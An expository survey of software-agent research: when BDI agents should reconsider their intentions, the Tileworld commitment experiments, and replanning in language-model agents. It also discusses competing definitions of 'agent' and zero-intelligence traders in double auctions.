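Pursuing goals and reacting to events are in tension. Most goals require several actions that are worth little separately, so an agent's earlier choices have to govern its later ones. For example, an agent that has booked a van for Thursday needs to have the goods ready by then. Reacting means letting new information overrule earlier choices. Checking whether news affects the plan also takes time that the agent could have spent carrying it out.

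The belief-desire-intention (BDI) design is meant to balance the two by treating an intention as a commitment that the agent normally keeps but can drop. The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do. Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that intentions in this theory limit what a person has to think about. Someone who has decided to cook pasta for the family on Saturday needs to work out where to get the ingredients, and can ignore options that don't fit that plan. The plan is also partial, since it needn't specify how many grams of cheese to buy or what to put in the shopping cart first.

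In Wooldridge's version, the agent goes through four steps each time it receives a percept:

1. It revises its beliefs in the light of the percept.
2. It works out its options from its beliefs and its current intentions. These options are what the design calls "desires".
3. It filters its intentions, dropping those that are no longer achievable or worth the cost, keeping the rest, and adopting new ones from among the options.
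4. It executes an intention that it can carry out immediately as an action.

If $B$, $D$ and $I$ now stand for the agent's current beliefs, desires and intentions, the third step must satisfy

$$filter(B, D, I) \subseteq I \cup D$$

Each of the agent's intentions is therefore either one it already had or one it has just chosen from its options. This design is a special case of the agent with internal states. The internal state consists of the beliefs, desires and intentions. The first three steps update that state, as $next$ does, and the fourth chooses the action.

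In the earlier example of buying 40 bottles of lemonade for a street fair, the agent intends to get the bottles and, as a means to that, to order them from the cheapest supplier. When it learns that this supplier has sold out, it revises its beliefs, finds that two other suppliers are still options, and replaces its intention to order from the first with an intention to order from one of them. It keeps the broader intention to get the bottles. If it learns instead that the organisers have cancelled the fair, it drops both intentions.

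### When to reconsider

As written, these steps make the agent review all its intentions at every percept, which takes too much time. In Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), the agent first updates its beliefs and then applies a test called "reconsider". If the test is positive, the agent generates options, filters its intentions and, if necessary, makes a new plan. Otherwise it takes the next step of its current plan.

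*Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999) describes an ideal test under which an agent would deliberate whenever, and only when, this would change its intentions. The paper illustrates reconsideration with a simulated robot, Milou, that has to fetch potato crisps from two rooms in a factory. Milou finds the main door of the first room closed. The only other way in is through a cluttered corridor, so Milou goes to the second room instead. When it comes back, the door is still closed, and since it has no other errand to do first, it takes the corridor. The closed door made Milou deliberate both times, but only the first deliberation changed its intentions. By the ideal standard the second was unnecessary, though it is hard to see how Milou could have known this without deliberating.

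A practical test therefore has to estimate the result of deliberation. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned Bratman's theory into a software design in which the agent ignores options that conflict with its current plans unless a "filter override" lets one through. Cariani argues that the override must take much less computation than deliberation, because otherwise the agent might as well deliberate all the time. The override will also make mistakes, because one that always predicted the result of deliberation correctly would make deliberation unnecessary.

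Bratman and his co-authors didn't specify how the override should work. In Cariani's view, the later proposals that are detailed enough to use are either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is good enough in a single respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. For a purchasing agent, this might be the price per bottle. If an offer were 30 per cent below the agreed price, the agent would reopen the decision and only then look into the seller's reliability and delivery times.

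### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, measured how different levels of commitment affect an agent's effectiveness. They used a simplified form of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Marc Ringuette had designed for testing agents. In the original, an agent pushes tiles into holes while avoiding obstacles, and objects appear and disappear as it works. Kinny and Georgeff removed the tiles, and their agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. The agent planned a route to one hole at a time.

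They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's movements, how long planning took, and how long the agent followed a plan before making a new one. A cautious agent replanned after every step, an intermediate one after four steps, and a bold one only when it had completed its plan. For each combination of settings, they measured the agent's effectiveness over five games, meaning its score as a share of the highest possible score.

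When planning took a long time, the bold agent did best. Suppose, as an invented example, that making a plan takes four units of time, each move takes one, and the nearest hole is eight moves away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The intermediate agent plans twice and takes 16. The cautious agent plans eight times and takes 40, by which time the hole may well have disappeared.

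When planning took little time, the cautious agent caught up with the bold one in worlds that changed quickly. In such a world, a bold agent spends much of its time walking towards holes that no longer exist, while a cautious agent notices at the next step that a hole has gone.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested an otherwise bold agent that replanned if its target disappeared. This agent did better than the more cautious ones throughout. Checking that single fact, in effect a very simple filter override, let it avoid the most wasteful result of commitment.

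This last result is the most useful of the three for designing an agent, but Wooldridge omits it from his summary of the experiments. He also leaves out the time planning takes, and reports only that bold agents do well when the world changes slowly and cautious ones tend to do better when it changes quickly. The experiments suggest that a purchasing agent in a fast-moving market would do better to stay with a plan and watch for the few events that would ruin it. A reader of the textbook might instead conclude that the agent should reconsider its plans constantly.

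The main limitation is that the agents had perfect knowledge of the present state of the grid, and getting it took no time or effort. This particularly favours the bold agent that watches its target. To find out whether a supplier has sold out, a purchasing agent may have to send an email and wait for a reply, so even this simple check could be slow or unreliable. The holes also appeared and disappeared at random, whereas a supplier may change its price because of what the buyer has just done.

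### Later tests of commitment

Pollack repeated the comparison in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, using a richer version of Tileworld. The agent had more to deliberate about because it had to maintain its fuel supply, could build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

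More committed agents tended to do better. The most committed agent had a statistically significant lead over the least committed at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world the scores varied too much to separate the two, and in the fastest both agents failed at nearly everything. The value of commitment rose with the rate of change and then fell, but it never became negative. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. In a faster world an agent has less time to think, so it benefits more from the thinking time that commitment saves. But it also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by missing a good opportunity.

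In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, when planning took no time, the cautious agent overtook the bold one once the world made about 28 moves for each of the agent's. Slower planning hurt the cautious agent most. This fits Kinny and Georgeff's results and probably explains why Pollack never saw commitment do harm, since deliberation took time in Pollack's experiments.

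Their main interest was in an agent that set its own level of commitment. It treated deliberation as one more action and compared the estimated value of thinking with that of moving. In Tileworld this came down to a short rule. The agent continued towards its hole as long as

$$\text{distance to the hole} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

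If the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, an agent three steps from its target keeps going, while one seven steps away stops to look for something closer. When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious one at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. However, Schut and Wooldridge gave the agent the world's rate of change in advance, which a trader would rarely know.

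All these experiments compared agents with one another, not with the best possible performance. Simari and Parsons (2004), in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, tried to supply that standard by treating Tileworld as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a problem from which one can calculate the action with the highest expected long-run reward in every possible state. An agent that follows the resulting list of actions is purely reactive in Wooldridge's sense, yet no agent can outperform it, because the state already includes the position of the agent and of every hole, and knowing the past would not improve its choices.

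The difficulty is the length of the list. On a grid of $n$ by $n$ squares, the agent can be on any of $n^2$ squares, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so the number of states is

$$n^2 \times 2^{n^2}$$

This comes to about a million for a 4 by 4 grid and about $10^{16}$ for a 7 by 7 grid, so Simari and Parsons had to use approximations, such as considering only the three nearest holes. On the 7 by 7 grid, the best approximation beat a BDI agent even when planning took the BDI agent no time. On a 20 by 20 grid, the BDI agent did much better in slowly changing worlds and never did worse. Committing to a plan therefore seems to be a good shortcut for problems too big to solve exactly. The cola purchase is small enough to solve exactly, so an agent that makes it needs no theory of intention.

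Evidence from outside Tileworld is scarcer. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* reports that more cautious agents did better in a fast-changing simulation of air combat. They were cautious in that they took account of every fact about the situation on which their reasoning about a subtask depended. This makes them more like the bold agent that watched its target than an agent that replans at every step.

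### Replanning in language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents now face the same choice. A common method, ReAct, prompts the model to reason before every action, which makes it cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. In *Learning When to Plan* (2025), Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues varied how often a model planned in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a maze-like network. The model did best when it planned every few steps, and worse when it planned at every step or never.

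Planning too often can do harm even when it takes no time. Both environments paused while the model was planning, so the loss must have a different cause from the similar one in Tileworld. Paglieri and colleagues attribute it to instability. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, apparently because new and imperfect plans kept replacing old ones before any had produced results.

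Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, since it tended to plan always or never. Training worked better. A much smaller model that had learned when to plan scored slightly higher than the large one (0.387 against 0.379) and produced 85 per cent fewer tokens, the word fragments that models generate. Both models date from 2024, so current ones may well follow the instruction better.

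Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, dropped the assumption that the agent can see everything. In one of their tests, an agent has to reach a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing which rooms connect. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, while an aggressive one guesses the missing connections and plans the whole route. Both kinds solved similar shares of the problems. When the aggressive agents received statistics about how the rooms were usually arranged, they needed about 40 per cent fewer calls to the model than the conservative ones, but they attempted more moves that failed. They also treated the statistics almost as facts, for example by assuming a connection that existed 83 per cent of the time. A failed move in this building does little harm, but a purchasing agent that assumed a usual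 discount in the same way might commit its owner to a bad order.

In these experiments, too, the environment did not change while the model was thinking. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), developers conventionally train models to reason under the same condition, which works well for tasks such as coding, where nothing happens until the agent acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) describes an agent for environments that keep changing while it reasons. One process reasons continuously about a longer plan, while a second takes over at the end of each time step to choose an action before the deadline. Giving the second process more time makes the agent more adaptable, but the second process then has less of the first one's reasoning to use.

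If planning comes to take negligible time and computation, the original argument for commitment becomes much weaker. In *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, Tewari (2026) models an agent that can repair its plan, make a new one or give up when something goes wrong. Each change to the plan carries a penalty, because other people and programs may be relying on it. Tewari proves that if replanning itself uses no resources, this reliance is the only reason to keep a repaired plan that is worse than a fresh one. The proof assumes that a fresh plan is the best one available, which was evidently not true of the plans that Paglieri and colleagues' agent made at every step.

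Suppose a supplier drops out while an agent is arranging a street fair. The agent can repair its plan by changing two bookings, or adopt the best new plan, which changes eight but is 6 dollars better before counting the cost of changing bookings. Repair is the better choice if each changed booking costs more than a dollar in fees or lost goodwill. Tileworld had no such fees or lost goodwill, because nobody else was counting on the agent to reach a particular hole.

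## Objections that the definition admits too much, 1994 to 2001

Wooldridge's formal model applies to a thermostat as easily as to a purchasing agent with plans and commitments. Although this breadth is convenient in a model, it is a problem in a definition, because if every thermostat counts as an agent, the word may no longer distinguish agents from other machines.

The most extreme example is the transistor, a simple electronic switch, which comes from Wooldridge and Jennings's own 1994 workshop paper. They used it there to argue for rejecting the action-based definition. It is easy to mistake for an objection to the four properties because Franklin and Graesser quote those properties from a later version of the paper, which appeared in 1995 under the same title.

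A transistor also has the four properties, but only if each is read very loosely. It switches without anyone's intervention, responds almost instantly to a change in voltage, serves a purpose the circuit's designer had in mind, and passes a signal to the next component. Read this loosely, the properties also apply to a thermostat, which maintains a set temperature and signals to a boiler, and to the mail notifier xbiff.

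The 1995 wording gives grounds for resisting this objection. A pro-active agent does more than respond to its environment, and these three devices only respond. They also don't use a communication language. But the definition requires only "some kind of" control and "some kind of" language, and it doesn't specify how much initiative is enough. The objection is therefore weak if the definition is read strictly, but it becomes strong when people read it loosely, as they are likely to when, for instance, their company wants to call its product an agent.

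### Feedback and persistence

Franklin and Graesser tested several definitions on a payroll program, which takes in hours and pay rates and produces payslips. They pointed out that every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if "environment" means whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output. IBM's definition required some degree of independence, and they asked whether a payroll program would have it if it started itself on a certain day each month. They also asked whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and "a decidedly primitive communication language" would have Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties, but did not answer. They suspected that each definition was based on the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was true of their own.

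Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. The system's designers can set this agenda, as they do for software agents. The new conditions are feedback and persistence. A thermostat meets both because it turns on the heating, senses the room warming up, and then turns the heating off. A payroll program normally meets neither, because its payslips don't change the hours it will read next month and it "runs once and then goes into a coma" until someone calls it again.

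A spell checker that goes through a finished document fails for the same reasons. But Franklin and Graesser thought one that watched the user type and corrected mistakes as they occurred might well be an autonomous agent. Both versions have the same task, so the task doesn't determine whether a program is an agent. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment. On their account, a robot with only visual sensors stops being an agent in an environment without light.

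Franklin and Graesser did not discuss xbiff, but their definition seems to exclude it. The program runs continuously, but changing its icon does nothing to the mailbox it monitors. The mailbox changes only if the user sees the icon and reads the mail, whereas Franklin and Graesser wrote that an agent needs no other entity to interpret and use its output.

| System | 1995 properties, read loosely | 1995 properties, read strictly | 1996 definition |
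|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program that starts itself each month | agent | not an agent | not an agent |
| Spell checker that runs on request | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent |
| Spell checker that corrects during typing | agent | not an agent | probably an agent |
| Thermostat | agent | not an agent | agent |
| xbiff | agent | not an agent | probably not an agent |

The 1996 definition excludes the ordinary payroll program, as Franklin and Graesser wanted, but a small change to the program would make it qualify. If it kept a running total of the tax withheld that year, writing the total to a file in March and reading it in April, its output would affect what it senses later. If it also stayed running between pay days, it would meet both conditions, though hardly anyone would consider it a different kind of software. The ten-line cola script also qualifies, because each order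 raises the stock count that the script later reads. Feedback matters because a mistake in a loop can build on itself, but it has little to do with how sophisticated a program is.

Franklin and Graesser expected their class of agents to be too large to be useful without further divisions, so they drew up a table of nine properties. Every agent in the class is reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous, meaning that it runs as a continuous process. The other five properties define smaller classes of agents that communicate, learn from experience, move between machines, act flexibly instead of following a script, or have a believable personality. In this scheme, an agent with the four properties Wooldridge and Jennings listed in 1995 is a "communicative agent", and Hayes-Roth's is a "reasoning agent".

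Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent, calling it one of the strange results that a definition can have at the extremes, but their table doesn't fit well with this verdict. It gives "pro-active" as another name for "goal-oriented" and explains both as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat does simply respond, so it lacks a property that every autonomous agent is supposed to have. Franklin and Graesser must have been reading initiative as loosely as the critics of the 1995 definition do.

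Another complaint was that the definition does not explain autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, attribute this point to Charles Petrie. Franklin and Graesser answered that a system is autonomous if it pursues its own agenda. Their example was an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells it. Since the agent serves its own drive both by consulting George and by obeying him, they considered it autonomous, though only just, and thought such an agent quite useless.

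A shop owner might well find such an agent useful, since owners often want software that asks them and then obeys. But an "agenda" of this kind doesn't measure how independent an agent is of its principal. The 1995 wording does better because it requires an agent to operate without the direct intervention of others, and an agent that must ask its owner before every purchase does not meet that requirement.

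### Defences of a broad definition

One reply is that these objections matter little. Russell and Norvig had offered the notion of an agent as a tool for analysis, and Franklin and Graesser agreed that only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries. In *The Agent Test*, Huhns and Singh (1997) borrow an example from the computer scientist Ronald Brachman, who tried to define an elephant as a large, grey, four-legged animal with a trunk. Baby elephants, albinos and elephants that have had accidents are counterexamples, yet people easily recognise elephants. Nwana's *What is an agent?* (1996) puts the chance of a consensus definition at "nil", partly because researchers don't own the word as they own "fuzzy logic", since people already use it for travel agents and the like.

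Treating the definition as a tool works well for a researcher with a particular purpose. Lillis (2012), in *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems*, adopted the four properties for a system that manages conversations between programs. Social ability was essential because the system is useless to software that can't send and receive messages. Mobility didn't affect the work, so Lillis left others to decide whether agents need it. This approach helps less when someone has to apply a rule about "agents" to a particular program, since the rule either covers the program or doesn't.

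The properties can also come in degrees. Franklin and Graesser put human beings at the high end, with many senses, many possible actions and conflicting drives, and the thermostat at the low end, with one or two senses and a single action. Present-day scales of autonomy for AI systems also use degrees. Grading the properties avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but the four don't form a single scale. For example, a share-trading program may respond within a millisecond but never take any initiative, while a research assistant may take plenty of initiative but need a day to detect a price change.

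Wooldridge's 1999 distinction between agents and intelligent agents is another reply, since it counts thermostats and xbiff as agents but not as intelligent agents. Jennings and Wooldridge treat the two examples in the same way. But Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, deny that either is an agent, because neither is capable of flexible action. The disagreement is only about the word "agent", since all three works describe thermostats and xbiff as acting autonomously in an environment but lacking flexibility.

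Wooldridge also describes intelligent agents as having to work in rapidly changing, unpredictable or open environments where actions may well fail. Payroll processing is his example of a job for which an obedient, literal-minded computer is acceptable. This suggests asking whether a program needs the abilities on the list in its environment, which is a more practical question than whether it is an agent. The cola script needs very little flexibility if the wholesaler always has cola at the same price, but much more if the wholesaler may run out, raise the price or go out of business.

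### Ascribed agency and built-in attributes

The four properties are attributes of a system, so an engineer can examine a program to find out whether it runs without intervention or can send messages. In 1994, however, Wooldridge and Jennings wrote that perhaps the most widely held view was that an agent is something that *appears* to have beliefs and desires, which makes agency something that observers ascribe to a system.

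By itself, the ascription view excludes even less than a list of attributes does. Wooldridge and Jennings cite Nigel Seel's doctoral thesis, which showed that people can consistently ascribe beliefs and desires to very simple automata. If consistency were enough, a transistor and Shoham's light switch would both be agents. The standard reply is McCarthy's requirement that a mental description be useful, which rules out both.

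Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, ascribed goals to things instead of whole minds. In their framework, an object is anything with attributes and possible actions, an agent is an object with a goal, and an autonomous agent also has motivations, which let it generate its own goals. Greed, for example, might give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. The goal of an agent that isn't autonomous may belong to someone else. A coffee cup is therefore an agent while it holds someone's coffee or serves as a paperweight, even though it perceives nothing, and it is only an object when it serves nobody's purpose.

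Luck and d'Inverno counted even a cup as an agent because they thought that acting for someone or something is what defines an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted a dictionary's definition of an agent as one who exerts power or produces an effect, but had left out its second sense, one who acts for another. Luck and d'Inverno's view brings back the principal, whom the four properties omit, though a cup represents its principal in a much weaker sense than a legal agent does. It also separates acting for someone from being autonomous, so a program that buys whatever its owner asks for is an agent in their sense but not an autonomous one.

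Observers can disagree about whether something is an agent. In Luck and d'Inverno's example, a half-full cup of lemon tea stands on a café table. A waiter who thinks it belongs to a customer regards it as the customer's agent for storing tea and leaves it there. A waiter who thinks it was left behind regards it as an object and may clear it away. The waiter can easily settle the question by asking, but not by examining the cup, because the answer depends on the customer's purposes.

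The attribute and ascription accounts can also disagree about one system, in either direction. An auction program might open the bidding if nobody else does, raise its bid by a dollar whenever someone outbids it, stop at $50, and send its bids as labelled messages. It runs unattended, responds at once, takes some initiative and communicates, so it arguably has all four properties. But anyone who knows these rules can predict everything it will do. Ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing, so on the ascription view it isn't an agent.

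A chess program can produce the opposite result. Its opponent may well predict its moves best by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, since nobody could follow its calculations during a game. Yet the program may only take in a position, compute a move and stop. Such a program, like a compiler, is neither reactive nor pro-active in the 1995 sense.

Attributes also depend partly on the observer. Someone has to decide what counts as the environment, as the case of MYCIN and its typed answers showed, and how much initiative is enough. But once observers have stated those choices, they should reach the same verdict about the same program. On the ascription view, they may still disagree if they know different things about the program.

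Goals are a problem for both accounts. Barnard and Simon (2003), in *Three Paradigms of Rational Agency*, distinguish "broad" agents, which include anything that helps to explain a change, such as a glacier or a forest fire, from "narrow" agents, which direct their actions at goals. A glacier and a football player can both uproot a young tree, but only the player can do it on purpose. Barnard and Simon found no reliable way to tell real purpose from apparent purpose by watching what something does. The class of agents will probably be too narrow if the person building a model stipulates which things have goals, and it will be too broad if it includes everything that seems purposeful.

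Barnard and Simon suggest that a system genuinely pursues a goal only if it can represent that goal. Luck and d'Inverno disagree, since they allow a robot's goal to be implicit in the design of its hardware or software. By Barnard and Simon's criterion, a system that reorders cola might count as pursuing a goal if it stores its target as a number it can look up, but not if the reordering rule is wired into a circuit, even if both versions order the same cans.

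### Agents that work alone

The requirement of social ability leads to the opposite objection, that the 1995 definition excludes too much. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that runs in a Unix file system, where it moves around, compresses and backs up files, and pauses when the system is busy. It acts unattended, adapts to conditions and does useful work without being asked, but it seems to have no one to communicate with. Franklin and Graesser count it as an agent because communication is optional in their scheme, but on a strict reading of the four properties it does not qualify. Brooks's office robots probably don't qualify either, although Wooldridge and Jennings had rejected an earlier definition partly because it excluded those robots.

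In his chapter, Wooldridge requires intelligent agents to have social ability but discusses only agents acting alone, which adds to the awkwardness. This is consistent only if an agent can have social ability without using it. For instance, a space probe out of radio contact can still be capable of taking instructions.

If social ability is read as a capacity to communicate, the probe qualifies as an agent but Sumpy still does not. Sumpy's programmers could add a command for reporting which files it had compressed, and on a loose reading of "language" that would be enough to make it an agent, even though it would handle its files exactly as before. Teaching it to negotiate would be a substantial change, but one unrelated to looking after files. For a general definition, it therefore seems better to follow Franklin and Graesser and treat communication as a feature of only one class of agents,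 which includes traders because a trade needs another party.

Huhns and Singh took the opposite view and made sociability the test of an agent. In a 1997 column, they imagined adding a second copy of a program to the system in which the first is running. If the first copy doesn't behave differently, the program is not an agent. Running more slowly doesn't count, because the copies must somehow be aware of each other and adjust. But they don't have to exchange messages or even be autonomous.

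Mail notifiers and spreadsheets fail this test. So do some programs that search the web for documents, since two copies would fetch everything twice. The cola script also fails, because two copies that both read a count of nine would each order thirty cans. A network of sensing programs that tracks vehicles passes, because a new member helps the others to confirm or discard the tracks they have proposed. The test can be applied to a lone agent, since it concerns what the program would do alongside others. However, it would exclude a program that plans very well but ignores copies of itself.

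Buyers and sellers are usually different programs, so a test that uses identical copies doesn't suit most trade. In *A Multiagent Treatment of Agenthood*, Huhns and Singh extend the test to programs of different types by comparing how each behaves alone with how it behaves alongside the other. To pass, both must change their behaviour. A buyer and a seller that haggle both pass, but a purchasing program and the wholesaler's fixed price list it reads both fail, because the list stays the same whoever reads it.

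Two shops' pricing programs that undercut each other are a harder case. They seem to meet part of the test, since each behaves differently when the other is present and the test doesn't require messages. But Huhns and Singh also require that a mere adjustment to the environment could not have produced the change, and either program would make the same cuts in response to a list of prices that fell on a fixed schedule. To pass, one of them would have to treat the other as something that will respond, for example by keeping its price up because it expects the other to follow.

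## Software agents as traders and simulated consumers, from 1993

A pricing program that keeps its price up because it predicts that a rival will follow behaves as economists have long assumed shops do. But economists describe an agent by its preferences, information and available actions, and this description has less in common with Wooldridge and Jennings's four properties than the shared word "agent" suggests.

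Information corresponds roughly to percepts, and both descriptions include actions. But preferences are a stricter requirement than goals, because economists usually require them to be consistent. Suppose a purchasing program prefers cola to lemonade, lemonade to iced tea, and iced tea to cola, and will pay a dollar to swap a case of one drink for a case of another it prefers. If it starts with cola, a wholesaler could trade it iced tea, then lemonade, then cola again, leaving it with the same drink and three dollars less. The program could still act without anyone's intervention, respond to every offer at once, look for new swaps on its own initiative and send properly labelled messages, so it could have all four properties without meeting the economist's definition.

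The economist's model leaves out time and initiative. Its shopkeeper compares every possible order instantly, so the model cannot represent the right order placed too late. It also takes as given when the shopkeeper chooses and what the options are, so it doesn't explain how a shopkeeper comes up with a new option, such as selling umbrellas.

| | Economist's decision-maker | Agent with the four properties |
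|---|---|---|
| Aims | consistent preferences over outcomes | goals, which may conflict |
| Information | probabilities of the possible circumstances | percepts, which may be incomplete |
| Time | deciding takes none | responses must come in time |
| Initiative | chooses when the model presents a choice | looks for ways to pursue its goals |
| Other agents | part of the circumstances, or players in a game | parties to communicate with |

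A trading program can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the other. In 1993, two economists found that a market could work very well even when its trading programs fit neither.

### The double auction and the random traders

In a double auction, buyers announce bids and sellers announce asking prices whenever they like, and a sale happens when someone accepts the best price on the other side. Almost every major financial market uses this mechanism, according to Foresight's *Studies of interactions between human traders and Algorithmic Trading Systems*, a 2011 review for the British government. The economist Vernon Smith began studying it in the laboratory in the late 1950s. He gave each student buyer a private maximum price and each student seller a private minimum, and rewarded them for beating these limits. After a few short rounds, small groups of inexperienced students were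 trading close to the competitive equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer.

Smith also measured allocative efficiency:

$$\text{allocative efficiency} = \frac{\text{total gains that the traders made}}{\text{largest total gains they could have made}}$$

Suppose two buyers value a case of cola at $10 and $6, and two sellers have costs of $2 and $8. The largest possible total gain is $8, when the $10 buyer buys from the $2 seller and the other two don't trade. If the $6 buyer buys from the $2 seller first, that sale yields $4, and a sale between the remaining two adds $2. The total is then $6, so efficiency is 75 per cent. Efficiency doesn't depend on how traders divide the gains, so a sale between the $10 buyer and the $2 seller is fully efficient whether the price is $3 or $9.

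Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced student traders with software. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that the work grew out of a course on program trading, which many people had blamed for the stock market crash of 1987. Students in the course wrote trading programs and wanted their teacher to write one they could compete against. Gode and Sunder's program had a single line of code. It asked a random price between its cost and $200 when selling, and bid a random price between zero and its value when buying. It never proposed a price at which it would lose money, but it had no memory, learned nothing and wasn't designed to maximize its profit.

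Twelve copies of this program traded with one another, six as buyers and six as sellers. Theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and business students trading by hand had settled in the low eighties. The random traders' prices varied much more but moved towards the same range, and their market was about 99 per cent efficient, almost the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months searching their software for a mistake and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. When they removed the rule against losses, however, prices showed no sign of settling.

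These "zero-intelligence" traders are not economic agents in the usual sense, because they don't choose the best available action. They also lack at least two of the four properties. They ignore what happens in the market, so they are hardly reactive, and they have no goal. Yet the market as a whole behaved almost exactly as economists had predicted for traders who maximise their gains.

Sunder attributes most of the efficiency to the rules of the auction, particularly that traders must honour their offers and that higher bids take priority over lower ones. A simple case shows why these rules help even random bidders. Suppose a seller with no costs sells one unit to the highest bidder. One buyer values it at $1, and a very large crowd of others value it at $\beta$ dollars each, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. All of them bid random amounts up to their values, so the highest bid from the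 crowd is very close to $\beta$. The $1 buyer loses the unit if its own bid is lower than that, which happens with probability $\beta$, and the market then misses out on a gain of $1-\beta$. The expected loss is

$$\beta\,(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If the crowd values the unit at 90 cents, someone in it usually wins, but the loss is only 10 cents. At 10 cents, the loss is 90 cents but occurs only one time in ten. The worst case is 50 cents, where the market still achieves 75 per cent of the possible gain. Sunder gives this figure as the minimum for such a price system. If the seller instead chose a buyer at random, someone in the crowd would almost always win, and efficiency could be close to zero.

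Letting sellers name prices too raises the minimum to 81 per cent if the traders can keep trying. After a single round the minimum is only 50 per cent, because even one buyer and one seller who could both gain from a sale may fail to agree if each names a random price once.

### What an efficient market reveals about its traders

In 1997 the computer scientist Dave Cliff, later a co-author of the Foresight review, raised one objection to these results. He showed that random traders approach the equilibrium price only when supply and demand have suitable shapes. Suppose three buyers value a case of cola at $10 each and two sellers have costs of $2 each. Competition between the buyers should push the price up to $10, but random buyers usually bid much less, so prices stay well below that. Efficiency wouldn't suffer in this example, because any two sales produce the full gain of $16, although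 Foresight concludes that it would. Cliff's objection therefore weakens the claim about prices much more than the claim about efficiency.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that prices converged even in the kind of market Gode and Sunder used. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders and 1.70 with people. They compare the random traders' market to a wheat exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and a later one $736, with similar swings every day.

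Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute Gode and Sunder's claim that the rule preventing losses was a budget limit imposed by the market. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than the buyer has. But a buyer with $20 who values a case of cola at $10 can bid $15, and the organisers can't prevent this without knowing what the cola is worth to the buyer. The rule therefore describes how the traders behave. They never accept a deal that makes them worse off, which economists call individual rationality. The market failed without this behaviour, so Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that efficiency doesn't come from the auction's rules alone.

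They are right about the rule, and Sunder nearly concedes the point in a later account. Sunder assumes that traders have "the judgment to avoid losses" and concludes that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough for efficiency. The result is still striking, because avoiding losses is far easier than finding the best possible bid. A program that trades does not even need this judgment of its own, since its owner can supply it by setting a price limit.

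An efficient market is therefore poor evidence that any particular trader did well, that its traders are intelligent, or even that they have goals. Gode and Sunder found that people and random traders made nearly the same total profit, but that it was spread differently among individuals. A firm that hands its purchasing to software cares about its own share of the total, and it may be able to earn more than a random trader would. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, to find strategies that earned more in markets of zero-intelligence traders than those traders' own strategies did.

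### People and software in the same market

Cliff designed a slightly more capable program called Zero-Intelligence Plus (ZIP). Each trader adds a profit margin to its limit price, so a seller with a limit of $2.00 and a margin of 10 per cent asks $2.20. The trader changes its margin in response to market events, for example raising it after seeing a sale above its own asking price. The margin serves as a memory, which is an internal state in Wooldridge's sense. ZIP traders reached the equilibrium price in markets where random traders did not.

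Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut designed a program closer to the decision-maker of economic theory. It uses past bids and sales to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected gain. If a seller with a cost of $2 has an 80 per cent chance of selling at $3 and a 50 per cent chance at $4, the expected gains are 80 cents and $1, so the program offers to sell at $4.

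Both programs had traded only with other software until a team at IBM put versions of them in a double auction with people. Das, Hanson and colleagues (2001), in *Agent-human interactions in the continuous double auction*, report that the software consistently made larger gains. Each of their six experiments had equal numbers of people and programs. Foresight explains that the team compared each group's gains with what it would have earned if every sale had taken place at the equilibrium price. On average the software earned 102.6 per cent of this benchmark and the people 87.6 per cent. A score above 100 means that the software traded at better than the equilibrium price, at someone else's expense. But the people fell short of the benchmark by much more than the software exceeded it, so the two groups together missed some of the possible gains.

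Trading also stayed far from equilibrium throughout. Das and colleagues had not expected either result, because markets made up only of people or only of software had come close to perfect efficiency. Testing market software against copies of itself may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave among people.

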